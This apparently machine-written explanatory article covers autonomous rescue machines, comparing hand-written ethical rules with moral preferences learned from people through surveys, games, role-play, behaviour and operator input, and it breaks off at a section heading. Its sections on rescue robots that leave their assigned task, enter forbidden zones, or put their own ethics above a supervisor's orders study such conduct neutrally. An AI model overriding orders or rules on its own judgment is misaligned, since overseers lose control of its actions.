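# Learning moral preferences from people for autonomous rescue, and whose values the machine should follow

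## From written rules to learned values

An autonomous rescuer is a drone, robot or decision program that finds, ranks or helps people in danger without a human choosing each step. Many of its choices are technical, such as how to use its battery, but some are moral because they determine who comes to harm. Examples include which of two casualties to reach first and whether to leave one person to help three others. Engineers can write rules for such choices in advance, or they can ask people what they think is right, fit a statistical model to the replies and use the model to guide the machine. The second method requires someone to decide whose replies to use and what to do when they conflict.

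### What rescue machines do now

Much of the current work concerns triage, deciding the order of treatment when medics cannot treat every casualty at once. In November 2026 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the final of a three-year contest for machines that could help with triage. A University of Maryland team called RoboScout won with drones and three robot dogs. The drones map open ground, while the dogs go into buildings and look under vehicles, then point a camera at each casualty's face to estimate the pulse from tiny changes in skin colour. A program named Morty then uses statistics from real trauma cases to calculate how urgently each person needs evacuation. According to Infobae's *Un equipo universitario ganó USD 1,5 millones con perros robot y drones* (2026), RoboScout and its medics found every casualty the organisers had placed, while medics working without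 machines found about half.

Humans made the final decisions and gave all the treatment. The contest rules required ground robots to stay at least two metres from any patient and flying robots at least six, as TecnoAndroid's *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* explains, and the team steered its machines by hand for nearly 40% of each run. The programme's manager, Jeremy Pamplin, said the competing teams had trained their models mostly in simulated conditions and still had to test them on data from real trauma patients, according to UA.News' *Zespół z Maryland wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie DARPA*.

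Even when a medic has the last word, the machine's ranking is not morally neutral. *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous* (Tucker, 2026) describes a RoboScout rehearsal with a staged 13-vehicle pileup, two dozen casualties and two medics. Before the medics entered the site, coloured pins appeared on their tablets: red for high need, yellow for lower need, black for dead. The medics used the map to divide the casualties between them before seeing anyone up close. If the software marks a living person black, medics may never go to that person. Joshua Gaus, an engineer on the team, says in the University of Maryland's *Robot-Assisted Triage* that robots miss odd cases that a human would recognise but that were absent from their training data.

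In Ukraine, machines already evacuate people. In April 2026 a ground robot reached a 77-year-old woman who was walking out of the contested zone near Lyman. The blanket it carried was painted with the words "Grandma, get on!" Russian drones had made an ordinary evacuation impossible, according to Defense News' *Ukraine ramps up ground robot production to spare soldiers, haul ammo* (2026). Antena 3's *„Un eveniment istoric”. Ucraina a reușit o premieră mondială* (2026) reports that one army corps evacuated more than 600 wounded soldiers by ground robot in its first year of doing so, and that in October a brigade carried a wounded man out beneath a heavy drone flown by a human pilot. Remote control is still the norm, but autonomous driving has advanced, and one Ukrainian ground robot covered nearly 20 kilometres of a preset route without an operator's help. Ground robots perform at most 0.3%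 of medical evacuations, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot*.

Search is further along. The News International's *A red pixel in the snow* recounts how, in the Italian Alps in 2025, software examined 2,600 drone photographs of ground too dangerous for rescuers and flagged a few red pixels, which led them to a missing climber's helmet and body. A project at the Technical University of Denmark would combine finding people and helping them, with no human step in between. New Atlas' *Life-saving autonomous drone could find people who fall off ships* describes its prototype, which should eventually take off from a moving ship, find a person in the water and drop an inflatable life jacket. This raises hardly any moral question when one person is overboard, but if there are two people and one jacket, the drone has to choose who gets it.

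### Which of its choices are moral

Better sensors can help an autonomous rescuer determine how many people are in a cellar and how long the roof will hold, but not whether a child should come before an adult. Moral questions like this arise in three main places in rescue.

The most familiar dilemma is whom to reach first. A survey in *Human-in-the-Loop Ethical AI for Social Robots*, from California State University, Fullerton, asks the public whether age, gender, social status or merit should count when a rescue robot cannot save everyone, and whether the number of lives or the chance of survival should decide. The second dilemma is whether to enter a forbidden or dangerous area. A short cut through a burning street may save the person at the far end, but it may also break a rule meant to protect the machine, its passengers or people nearby. The third is whether to depart from orders. A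 rescue robot normally works for a supervisor, who assigns its task and oversees it during the mission. If it comes across two other victims on the way to the one it was sent to rescue, it must either pass them by or put the first victim's rescue at risk. The Fullerton survey also asks whether a robot's own ethical standard should ever override a direct order or the law.

### A robot with one written rule

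The best-known attempt to settle a rescue choice with a single rule comes from the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) built a small wheeled robot whose controller could put someone else's safety ahead of the robot's own. They based the rule on Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm by doing nothing.

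The design relies on a simulator that the researchers call a consequence engine. Every half-second, it simulates about 30 possible next moves, predicts how each would affect the robot and anyone nearby over the next ten seconds, and rates the danger. In the paper's worked example, a robot and a human are both heading for a hole. The robot has four possible moves, and danger is scored from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

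| Robot's next move | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into the human before the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls in |

Under the rule, if the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the move with the least unsafe outcome for the human. In the table, the human's danger depends on the robot's move, so the robot goes ahead and right, at some risk to itself.

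For the physical test, the researchers used a virtual hole 60 centimetres square and a second robot as a proxy human, which could not detect the hole and drove straight at it. The rescuing robot avoided the hole in every run when it was alone in the arena. In every run with one proxy human present, the rescuing robot left its course, blocked the proxy's path and turned it away from the hole. The paper does not report the number of runs.

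Then the researchers added a second proxy human, as far from the hole as the first. Over 33 runs, the robot saved one of the two 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models part 2*, attributes the 14 failures to what he calls dithering. The robot started towards one proxy human, turned almost at once towards the other, and ran out of time to save either.

The two proxy humans were in nearly equal danger, and the engine recalculated everything each half-second with no memory of its last choice, so a tiny change in position could reverse the result. The robot's successes were largely luck, occurring when one proxy human happened to start a little earlier or a little closer, so that the engine detected its danger first and the robot went there. Tossing a coin and sticking with the result would probably have saved one of the two in nearly every run. Winfield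 and his colleagues considered adding a tie-breaking rule but decided against it, partly because they thought ethicists should choose such a rule and partly because they wanted to test the robot on a balanced dilemma. A coin toss also would not have helped much with a harder version of the problem, in which one of the two is a child or has a better chance of surviving.

### The case for written rules and the case against

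One advantage of rules in rescue is predictability. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield worried that nobody could be certain the consequence engine took the most ethical option. They therefore applied formal verification, a way of proving by logic that a program meets its specification. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) reports that, to make this possible, they replaced the numerical danger scores with a logical comparison of how severe each outcome was and whether a human or a robot suffered it. Such a proof is much harder to get for a model with thousands of fitted parameters.

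Rules are also public. Winfield's fits in a few lines, and anyone can read it and object to it before a fire starts. A rule treats people equally in at least one sense. If it does not mention rank or nationality, a private and a general get the same treatment, even when the crew is tired. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) makes a related point against learning from preferences. Preferences are facts about people, who may prefer one victim to another out of prejudice. A machine that copies their preferences copies the prejudice, whereas a principle such as equality can rule it out.

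Proving that a machine follows its rule does not show that the rule is good. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes one proposed check, which compares the machine's choice in a dilemma with the choice an ethicist would make. This is sensible, but it brings back the human judgment that the rule was supposed to replace.

Rules also leave gaps, as the second proxy human showed, and they conflict with one another. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) illustrates these conflicts with a simulation that tested five hand-written rule sets on the same 1,000 random rescue maps. Each map had five victims with deadlines, several hazard zones that a norm required the vehicle to avoid, and one victim whom the user had assigned. The table shows the results for the version in which crossing a hazard zone broke the norm but took no extra time.

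| Rule set | May stop for other victims | Avoids hazard zones | Checks that the assigned victim can still be saved | Assigned victim saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 63.3% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | No | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 81.1% |

The names come from moral philosophy, where utilitarian ethics judges acts by their results and deontic ethics judges them by duties and prohibitions. Under the dutiful set, the machine stops for another victim only if it can still save the assigned one afterwards. This set also led to more rescues in total, with 1.54 victims per map against 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic set, so keeping a promise to one person did not reduce the number saved overall.

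The no-entry rule is a harder case because it can lose or save lives depending on the terrain. The amoral and deontic rows show that avoiding hazard zones led to the assigned victim's death on about 19 maps in 100. But when Muñoz-Avila and his co-authors made each hazard cell take five extra units of time to cross, driving around the hazard became quicker, and the deontic vehicle saved more assigned victims than the amoral one (81.3% against 72.6%). Whoever writes the rule has to guess in advance which kind of terrain the machine will meet.

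The trouble over weights shows in the formula that the utilitarian vehicle used to score a situation:

U = 100 × rescued + 50 × on board − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

The researchers set these numbers by hand. One person on board is worth 50 units of time, more than the 45 units any victim had to live, so the vehicle will make almost any short detour to pick someone up. The calculation also stops at pick-up, so it doesn't count the assigned victim's death if the detour causes it later. Programmers could fix that omission, but how much delay a rescue is worth is a moral judgment, and reasonable people will choose different numbers. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that the dutiful rules strike the best overall balance, but anyone who thinks a broken norm is trivial compared with a lost life could choose the amoral vehicle based on the no-penalty table.

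### Preferences, values and whose they are

If the weights are a matter of judgment, one response is to collect people's judgments. After discussing Winfield's robot, Procaccia (2022) presents this proposal in *Value Alignment*, a Harvard lecture, in three steps: gather people's choices in test cases, fit models to them, and combine the models into one decision. The Fullerton survey's organisers likewise want to use its replies as training data for robots. This general approach is called value learning, which means inferring from human answers or behaviour what a machine should aim at or avoid.

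A preference is a person's leaning towards one option over another, such as tea over coffee. A moral preference is a person's judgment of which action is right when the possible harm falls mainly on others. A value is the more lasting standard behind such judgments, and a person may use it to criticise their own choices. Suppose a volunteer sends a drone to a friend's house and admits the next day that friendship should not have counted. The choice revealed a preference, but the volunteer's value was impartiality. A model that learned only from the choice would have learned favouritism. Surveys and experiments record choices, so any claim about values is an inference from them. For *Exploring the Ethical Landscape of Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue*, Harbers, de Greeff and colleagues (2017) held workshops with rescue workers about their values and where those values conflict. This method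 is more direct, although people can also misdescribe their values in a workshop.

A supervisor's order directs the machine on one mission and need not reflect anyone's considered view of right and wrong. The source of values is the person, group or body whose moral preferences the builders design the machine to follow, and it need not be the supervisor. A coastguard officer might supervise a drone whose priorities came from a survey of people along the whole coast, and might disagree with those priorities. Builders can also keep written rules alongside learned values, as limits on what the machine may do whatever its model recommends.

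### Two burning buildings

A small case makes the choice concrete. A drone can reach only one of two burning buildings in time, and no other help is near. Building A holds five adults, each with a 60% chance of rescue if the drone goes there. Building B holds an adult and a child, each with a 90% chance. Multiplying people by chances gives the expected number of survivors, the average over many fires of the same kind:

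- Building A: 5 × 0.6 = 3.0 expected survivors
- Building B: 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 expected survivors

Winfield's rule does not determine where to go, because either flight leaves someone at the highest level of danger. A rule to save as many people as possible on average sends the drone to A. A rule to put children first and a rule to go where rescue is most likely to succeed both send it to B. To choose between these rules, someone has to decide how much a child's presence, or an extra 30 percentage points in the chance of success, should count against 1.2 expected survivors.

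## How moral preferences are elicited

Elicitation means drawing out a person's preferences through questions, choices, games or observed actions. To find out whether a drone should fly to building A or building B, for example, researchers can ask people, let them fly a simulated drone, or watch what real pilots do. These methods produce ratings, clicks or flight paths, and researchers have to make assumptions about the person to infer preferences from this data.

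| Method | What the person does | What researchers record | What they infer | What they must assume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Rates or explains what should matter | Ratings and words | Which considerations count, and how much | People know their preferences and can express them |
| Pairwise comparison | Picks one of two cases | The pick | How the person trades one feature against another | Only the features shown affected the pick |
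| Game | Makes choices in a simulated rescue | Choices and game statistics | Which moral principle the player favours | Players choose as they would in earnest, and each choice points to one principle |
| Role-play | Acts in a story and talks about it | Choices, diary and conversation | A written moral profile | Whoever interprets the story gets it right |
| Observed behaviour | Carries out a task | Actions, such as a flight path | The goal that would explain the actions | How well the person's actions serve their goals |
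| Live instruction | Directs the machine on one mission | Orders and marks on a map | Priorities for that mission | Orders and marks mean what the designers think they mean |

### Direct questions and the pictures that go with them

The simplest method is to ask people what should matter, as the Fullerton survey does with age and merit. Surveys are cheap and can cover situations that nobody has faced yet. But they work only if people know their moral preferences and can put them into words. *Serious Games for Ethical Preference Elicitation* (Deshmukh, Liang and colleagues, 2025) argues that people often can't.

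A question must also describe a situation, and the form of the description can change the answers. In *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) showed traffic scenes to 204 people, mostly students. Of these, 103 saw black-and-white line drawings and 101 watched colour 3D animations of the same scenes. For each scene, participants rated from 1 to 5 how relevant ten considerations, or moral attributes, were to what a driverless car should do. These included physical harm, vulnerability, social status, the pedestrian's own responsibility for the danger, and damage to the car. Some scenes were critical, such as brake failure in front of a crossing with a small child on it. In the non-critical scenes, the car only had to choose its position on the road, for example when passing someone in a wheelchair.

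In non-critical scenes, the average rating for damage to the car fell from 3.81 with drawings to 3.11 with animations, while the rating for physical harm rose from 3.58 to 3.77. In critical scenes, the rating for the pedestrian's responsibility rose from 3.12 to 3.55. Gros and colleagues conclude that animation makes people more utilitarian, by which they mean more concerned to minimise harm. The ratings for harm and the car fit that conclusion, but the responsibility ratings fit it less well, because blaming a pedestrian for crossing carelessly has little to do with minimising harm.

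A simpler explanation is that the animations looked more dangerous. Participants recognised non-critical scenes as non-critical 60% of the time with drawings and only 50% of the time with animations. Someone who thinks a car is about to hit a pedestrian will care less about the paintwork, even if their values haven't changed. The study can't show whether this explanation is right, because the two groups took part about a year apart and the formats differed in colour, movement, depth and detail.

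The list of attributes may also have steered people. Of the 101 participants who saw animations, 65 agreed that the ten attributes fully described the car's decision, compared with 52 of the 103 who saw drawings. Gros and colleagues see this as a sign of better understanding, but a vivid scene may instead keep people from thinking beyond what it shows. Eight people in each group proposed relevant additions, such as damage to the surroundings. Builders of a rescue drone who choose between a map with icons and a video of a burning street may therefore be shifting the drone's priorities before they collect any answers.

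### Choosing between two cases

A pairwise comparison shows two cases and asks which should be preferred. It forces people into trade-offs that a rating scale lets them avoid, since anyone can give a 5 both to saving children and to saving the greatest number. But the researcher records only the pick, so it takes several pairs to work out the reason. Suppose a volunteer sends the drone to the adult and child in building B and not to the five adults in building A. The volunteer may have wanted to save the child or may have wanted the surer rescue. Changing one feature at a time helps to separate these motives:

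- Replace the child in B with an adult. If the volunteer switches to A, the child's presence was necessary for the original choice.
- Keep the child, but lower the chance of rescue in B to 60%, the same as in A. If the volunteer switches to A, the better odds were necessary.

A volunteer who switches both times needed both reasons to give up the larger group.

This works only if the volunteer considers only what is on the screen. Someone may imagine that the adult in B is the child's mother, or that five adults could help one another out of the building, and the record will not show it. The number of pairs also grows quickly as features are added. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 possible cases and 523,776 pairs, so researchers ask about a small sample and fit a model to predict the rest.

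### The Southampton rescue game

Deshmukh and her co-authors at the University of Southampton wanted something more lifelike than a questionnaire, so they built a serious game, meaning a game with a purpose beyond entertainment. The player operates a drone that flies over a city putting out fires, and meets three kinds of dilemma:

- Two buildings are on fire at once, one with many people inside and the other with few. This is the utilitarian dilemma.
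- People need rescuing from a place that is unsafe for the drone, such as a very tall building or one that stores fireworks. This dilemma represents virtue ethics, which judges an act by the character it shows. The virtue here is bravery.
- A fire breaks out in a restricted area, such as an airport or a dock. This dilemma represents duty-based (deontic) ethics, because entering would break a rule.

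The game stores the player's choices along with other statistics, estimates how closely the choices agree with each of the three theories, and shows the player the result at the end. The paper gives no formula for this estimate. When the paper was published, the team had not yet validated the game with real users or compared it with questionnaires, but planned to do both. The team also suggested that drones could eventually learn from watching people play.

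CCAIS, the Southampton group behind the game, reports in *Best Demo Award at AAMAS 2025* that the game won the prize for best demonstration at a leading conference on systems of interacting software agents, and that anyone can play it online. The group's project page, *Ethical Alignment of AI Systems* (2025), lists no user study, but the page dates from two months before the conference. No later study seems to have appeared.

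The weakest step is the move from a choice to a theory. A player can easily enter the restricted area for utilitarian reasons, because 30 people are trapped there and the rule protects nobody at that moment. The other choices are just as ambiguous:

| Choice in the game | Theory it seems to support | Another reason for the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fly to the building with more people | Utilitarian | The player thinks rescuers have a duty to follow standard procedure, which is to save the most people |
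| Enter the fireworks store | Virtue ethics | The player thinks a drone is worth less than a life, which is a utilitarian calculation |
| Stay out of the airport | Duty-based | The player fears that the drone will hit a plane and kill far more people, which is also a utilitarian calculation |
| Enter the airport | Not duty-based | The player thinks the duty to save life outranks the no-entry rule |

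Another problem with the bravery dilemma is that neither the player, who is at a screen, nor anyone else on the rescue team is in danger, so the choice mainly shows how willing the player is to lose equipment.

The player's reason matters when the drone faces a case that was not in the game. Suppose two players both keep the drone out of the airport, one to follow the rule and the other to avoid hitting a plane. Then a fire breaks out there after all flights have stopped. The second player would want the drone to go in, but a drone that had learned only that both players were "duty-based" would stay out.

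A better test would vary the number of people trapped and the amount of air traffic between rounds. A player who goes in only when the runway is closed is probably thinking about consequences. A player who goes in for 30 people but not for one is harder to classify, because some duty-based theories permit breaking a rule when enough lives are at stake. Asking players for their reasons would help. Deshmukh and colleagues mention that a language model could do this through conversation, though their game doesn't include it.

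It is also unclear whether games get truer answers than questionnaires. Lyreskog, Pavarini and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Design Bioethics Methods*, randomly assigned British teenagers to a game or a written survey. Both posed the same dilemmas, in the same order, about software that tracks people's online activity to predict mental illness. The 103 players felt more present in the story and more absorbed by it than the 198 survey-takers did. But the two groups gave about equal ratings of how well their choices matched their values and what they would really do, so the study doesn't support the idea that a more engaging format produces more honest choices. One limitation is that the researchers had to exclude more people from the game group, many of them because they didn't return to the survey page after playing.

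A game may also change the preferences it is supposed to measure. In *Ashes or Breath* (2025), ten players in a mixed-reality fire had to save either a cat or a painting, and then went back to reconsider. They split five to five, and two changed their first choice. This is a success for a game that aims to make people reflect, but a researcher who wants to program a drone would have to decide which of the two choices to use.

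### Role-play read by a language model

Role-play captures people's reasons as well as their choices. *Beyond Value Elicitation* (De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti, 2025) tested it with ten players aged 21 to 66. The subject was digital privacy, but the method would work in much the same way for rescue. A researcher led two groups of five through scenarios such as a prize draw that might be a scam, and the players acted as themselves. They argued with one another, kept a diary of their decisions and regrets, and later met to compare the game with their own lives.

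The researchers put all this and their own notes into a table for each player. They gave the tables to ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 language model, with background documents on anthropology and instructions to act as an anthropologist. The model wrote a moral profile of each player. A few days after the game, the players answered ten new yes-or-no questions, such as whether they would scan a QR code outside a bar to get a discount, and the model tried to predict their answers.

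| What the model received | Anthropologist instructions? | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Full tables | Yes | 80% |
| Full tables | No | 70% |
| Yes-or-no game choices only | Yes | 63% |
| Yes-or-no game choices only | No | 41% |

Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so bare choices were useless to the model without instructions. One player's story suggests why the fuller record helped. The player found evidence of a scam but refused to go to the police, explaining that the police had ignored an earlier report. A yes-or-no record would contain only the refusal, which looks like indifference to crime. The explanation makes the refusal look like distrust of the police instead, which leads to different predictions.

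The test was small, with ten people answering ten questions each, and always guessing the most popular answer to each question might also have scored well. The profiles also depend on the researcher, who led the game, took notes and organised the tables. The model predicts what people would do, not what they think is right. Anyone using the method for rescue would need to ask people what the drone should do, as Gros and colleagues did with the car.

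### Inferring goals from behaviour

Researchers can also watch people work instead of asking them questions. Inverse reinforcement learning methods take a record of someone's behaviour, such as a pilot's flight paths, and search for the goal that would best explain it. If a pilot keeps following streams, the inferred goal places a high value on streams.

Moral preferences are hard to infer from behaviour because behaviour also depends on skill and knowledge. A pilot who passes building A to reach building B may care more about the child in B, may have misread the map, or may be following an order. A pilot who wants to save as many people as possible and always picks the best route for that goal would fly the same routes as one who wants to save as few as possible and always picks the worst route for that goal. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann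 that it is generally impossible to infer both a person's goals and how the person acts on them from behaviour alone. Researchers therefore have to learn how people act on their goals from other data or make an assumption about it, usually that people act on them fairly well.

The assumption that people act well is especially doubtful in an emergency, when pilots are tired and have seconds to decide. The method also needs many examples, but pilots rarely have to choose between two burning buildings, so most of what a program could learn from real flights is how to search.

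### Live instructions from an operator

An operator can also tell the machine what matters during the mission. In *Data sparse inference of operator spatial reward models in uncertain environments*, Ray, Pandey and Ahmed (2026) describe RINAO, one such system for search drones. The operator draws areas on a map, gives orders such as "Go north of the neighborhood", prioritizes features such as trails, and marks points to visit or avoid.

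RINAO divides the map into squares, 100 metres wide in the test, and gives each square a score:

score = sum of (weight of each feature × how strongly the feature applies to the square)

The features include nearness to a trail and being north of a neighbourhood. The operator is more likely to mark a square as a place to visit if it has a higher score. The program infers the features' weights from these marks, and a separate planner can then send the drone to high-scoring squares.

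The program still makes assumptions about the operator. Ordinary map features start with a weight of 0, an area the operator mentions in an order starts at 1.5, and anything on the priority list starts at 6. The program also assumes a 10% chance that the operator meant the opposite of what a mark indicates. The researchers tuned all these numbers by hand.

Ten public-safety experts, with a median of 13.5 years' experience, tried RINAO on an invented search for a missing backpacker across 39 square kilometres of Colorado mountains. Ray and colleagues compared it with a standard inverse reinforcement learning program that learned from flight paths drawn by the same experts. In the table, a perfect score is 1 on every measure except the last, where it is 0.

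| Agreement with the expert on | RINAO | Inverse reinforcement learning | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features, listed freely | 0.18 | 0.17 | Yes |
| Important features, ranked from a given list | 0.43 | 0.39 | No |
| The best flight path | 0.45 | 0.38 | No |
| The better path in each of 12 pairs | 0.57 | 0.49 | No |
| The value of 21 locations (error) | 0.025 | 0.062 | Yes |

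RINAO did no worse than the rival program on any measure, but neither captured the experts' preferences very well. The difference in the freely listed features is significant but tiny, and both scores are poor. The location result looks better for RINAO, but the researchers divided each error by the program's own uncertainty, so greater uncertainty lowers the error. RINAO's clearest gain is in effort, since it needed 1.6% as many points on the map as its rival and computed the weights in under 2 seconds rather than 14. One expert found it hard to choose a single flight path to draw, which suggests that the drawn paths were a poor guide to what the experts wanted.

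No aircraft flew in this test. In an earlier study, *Human-Centered Autonomy for UAS Target Search*, Ray, Laouar and colleagues (2023) fed input from five rescuers into simulated searches that used a forerunner of the system. The simulated drone found 18% more victims than it did with current automated flight methods.

The experts used the system in very different ways. When told to search the southern valley, some ordered the drone into it, while others ordered it to stay out of the northern valley or drew a no-fly zone there. One expert placed 190 points and another placed six. Several wanted to direct the drone to peaks and ridges, but these were not among its map features, so it could not learn that they mattered. But RINAO displayed the scores it had inferred, and the experts could correct them. One revised the inputs 17 times. An operator who sees a wrong inference on the map can correct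 it before the drone takes off, whereas someone who fills in a survey usually never learns how the program interpreted the answers.

### Where to search and whom to save

All the experts were looking for the same backpacker, so their preferences about where to search gave almost no information about whom to save. An operator who sends the drone to a sheltered hollow after a snowstorm is predicting where the missing person went. Finding the person elsewhere would show that the prediction was wrong, but no discovery could refute a preference for saving children first.

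Ray and colleagues built this difference into the forerunner's planner by setting the reward for finding the victim higher than any score on the operator's map. Otherwise, the drone might keep visiting the operator's favourite areas and ignore evidence that the person was elsewhere. The operator's preferences about where to search are useful only as a means of finding someone, but a preference about whom to save helps set the goal itself, so the planner has no higher goal to check it against.

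The two kinds of preference become mixed when more than one person is missing. Suppose an adult is lost in a northern valley and a child in a southern one, and two operators both mark the valleys as equally important. The first thinks the drone has a 60% chance of finding the adult and a 30% chance of finding the child, but considers the child's rescue twice as important. Multiplying chance by importance gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for the north and 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 for the south. The second thinks both chances are 50% and both rescues are equally important, so the valleys also tie, at 0.5 each. Their maps look the same, but if a later mission offered equal chances of finding an adult or a child, only the first operator would prioritize the child.

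RINAO doesn't carry such a mistake forward because it discards the inferred weights and infers new ones from each new set of inputs. A system meant to learn lasting moral preferences can't do that, so its builders would have to ask operators separately how likely the drone is to find each person and whom it should try to reach first if the chances were equal.

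## Turning answers into a model that chooses

A medic's choices between buildings in 40 test cases won't cover every fire a drone might face, so researchers use them to fit a utility function, a formula that scores each option so that higher scores match the medic's choices. The drone can then score buildings the medic never saw.

### From features to a score

Researchers first describe each option by its features, which are facts expressed as numbers, and give each feature a weight for how much it matters to the person. The option's score is the weighted sum of its features, like the one RINAO uses for squares on a map.

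We can describe each of the two burning buildings with two features: the expected number of survivors and whether a child is inside (1 for yes, 0 for no). A medic's weights might be 1.0 per expected survivor and 0.3 for a child's presence.

- Building A: (1.0 × 3.0) + (0.3 × 0) = 3.0
- Building B: (1.0 × 1.8) + (0.3 × 1) = 2.1

A scores higher. According to the weights, this medic values a child's presence as much as 0.3 of an expected survivor. A leads by 1.2 expected survivors, so B would score higher only if the weight for a child exceeded 1.2.

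Despite its name, a utility function need not express utilitarian ethics. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* that it can include features unrelated to future benefits, such as a kidney patient's past crimes. A rescue formula could likewise give weight to a promise the drone's operators made to one victim, or to whether a victim started the fire.

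### From scores to probabilities

People don't always choose the option with the higher score, especially when the scores are close. The Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952, allows for this by turning the difference between two scores into a probability:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. For the medic, the difference is 3.0 − 2.1 = 0.9, so the model predicts A with a probability of about 0.71.

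| Score of A minus score of B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 57% |
| 0.9 | 71% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 98% |

The 71% is a prediction about the medic. A drone that uses the formula would normally fly to the building with the higher score, so predictions of 51% and 98% would send it to the same building.

If both weights double, to 2.0 and 0.6, the exchange rate stays the same but the probability of choosing A rises to 0.86. The ratio between the weights therefore shows what the medic cares about, and their overall size shows how consistently the medic chooses. A medic with the doubled weights gives steadier answers than the first medic but doesn't value survivors twice as much.

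### How one answer moves the weights

Nobody knows the medic's weights at the start, so a program begins with a guess and adjusts it to fit the answers. It looks for the weights under which the medic's actual answers were most probable. To do this, it gives each answer a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model had assigned to it. If the medic picks A, as predicted, the penalty is 0.34. If the medic picks B, it is 1.24. The program then shifts each weight in the direction that lowers the penalty:

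change in weight = step size × (actual answer − predicted probability of A) × (feature in A − feature in B)

The actual answer is 1 for A and 0 for B, and the programmer sets the step size. The table shows the effect of one more answer with a step size of 0.1.

| | Before | If the medic picks A | If the medic picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight per expected survivor | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.91 |
| Weight for a child's presence | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
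| Predicted probability of A next time | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Picking B moves the weights about two and a half times as far as picking A, because the model gave A the higher probability. It also moves both weights, since we can't tell from one answer whether the weight on survivors was too high or the weight on the child too low. If the buildings differed only in whether a child was inside, the answer would move only the child's weight. In practice, a program goes through all the answers many times until the weights barely change.

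The program can explain an answer only in terms of the features it has. The formula has no weight for the chance of success, so if the medic picked B only because that rescue was more likely to succeed, the program attributes the choice to the child instead, and the drone goes on to favour children.

### When a weighted sum is the wrong shape

Even if a model includes the right features, the people it learns from may not decide by adding them up. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who, when choosing between kidney patients, cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. A weighted sum that counts dependents can't represent this, because it must treat the step from three to four like the step from none to one. A neural network might learn the pattern, but nobody could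 identify it by inspecting the network.

Cousins and his co-authors propose a model with two stages. The first applies a separate rule to each feature. The rule may ignore the feature, reduce it to yes or no, or count each extra unit for less. The rule for one feature can also depend on another, as when dependents matter more if the patient is young. The second stage combines the results, for example with the Bradley–Terry model. The model learns the first-stage rules from each person's choices. On kidney-allocation data, it predicted choices as well as earlier models or better, and its rules were readable.

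The medic's formula already contains such a rule, since a child's presence counts as 1 whether the building holds one child or four. Whoever chose that feature decided that a second child would count only as one more expected survivor.

The second stage can change the decision too. Cousins and colleagues describe people who simply count how many features favour each option, which psychologists call tallying. Building A has more people in it, while building B has a child in it and a better chance of rescue. A medic who tallies therefore picks B by two features to one, although the weighted sum favours A.

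One reason to keep the weighted sum anyway is that freer formulas need more answers. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) proved this for the extreme case in which researchers assume only that more of each good thing is never worse. The number of questions needed to find the best option for two people together can then grow exponentially with the number of features. With a weighted sum and a good method, it grows only a little faster than the number of features. No volunteer will answer thousands of questions, so researchers have to assume some simple structure, and their model will be wrong about people who don't fit it.

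### Choosing the next question

Random questions often waste the volunteer's time. If one building has five more expected survivors than the other and neither holds a child, nearly everyone gives the same answer, so the program learns almost nothing. At each step, active learning chooses the question whose answer is expected to give the model the most information.

One kind of method uses the version space, the set of all weights that fit the answers so far. Suppose the program has fixed the weight per survivor at 1 and knows that the weight for a child lies between 0 and 2. It asks the medic to choose between two buildings, one with a child and the other with one more expected survivor. If the medic chooses the child's building, the weight is above 1, and otherwise it is below. The next question halves the range again. After five questions, the range has shrunk from 2 to about 0.06.

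With many features, exact halving is too hard to compute, so programs approximate it by asking about a pair that the current weights score as nearly equal. Keswani and his co-authors tested a version that drew 1,000 random pairs before each question and asked about the pair closest to a tie.

But some ties are useless. If two buildings are identical, every possible set of weights scores them equally and the medic's answer is a coin toss. Bayesian active learning avoids such questions by keeping track of how probable each set of weights is. It looks for a pair on which the plausible weights disagree, with some strongly favouring A and others strongly favouring B. The measure it uses is:

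expected information = uncertainty of the overall prediction − average uncertainty of the predictions from each set of weights

If the buildings are identical, both terms are at their maximum, so the difference is zero. If different weights confidently predict different answers, the first term is high and the second is low, so either answer rules out many weights.

Both methods rely on earlier answers. In the halving example, if a medic answers the first question wrong by mistake, the program searches only the wrong half of the range from then on. Such errors do less damage in real programs, but an early mistake or a change of mind still affects which questions they ask later.

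### When random questions do as well

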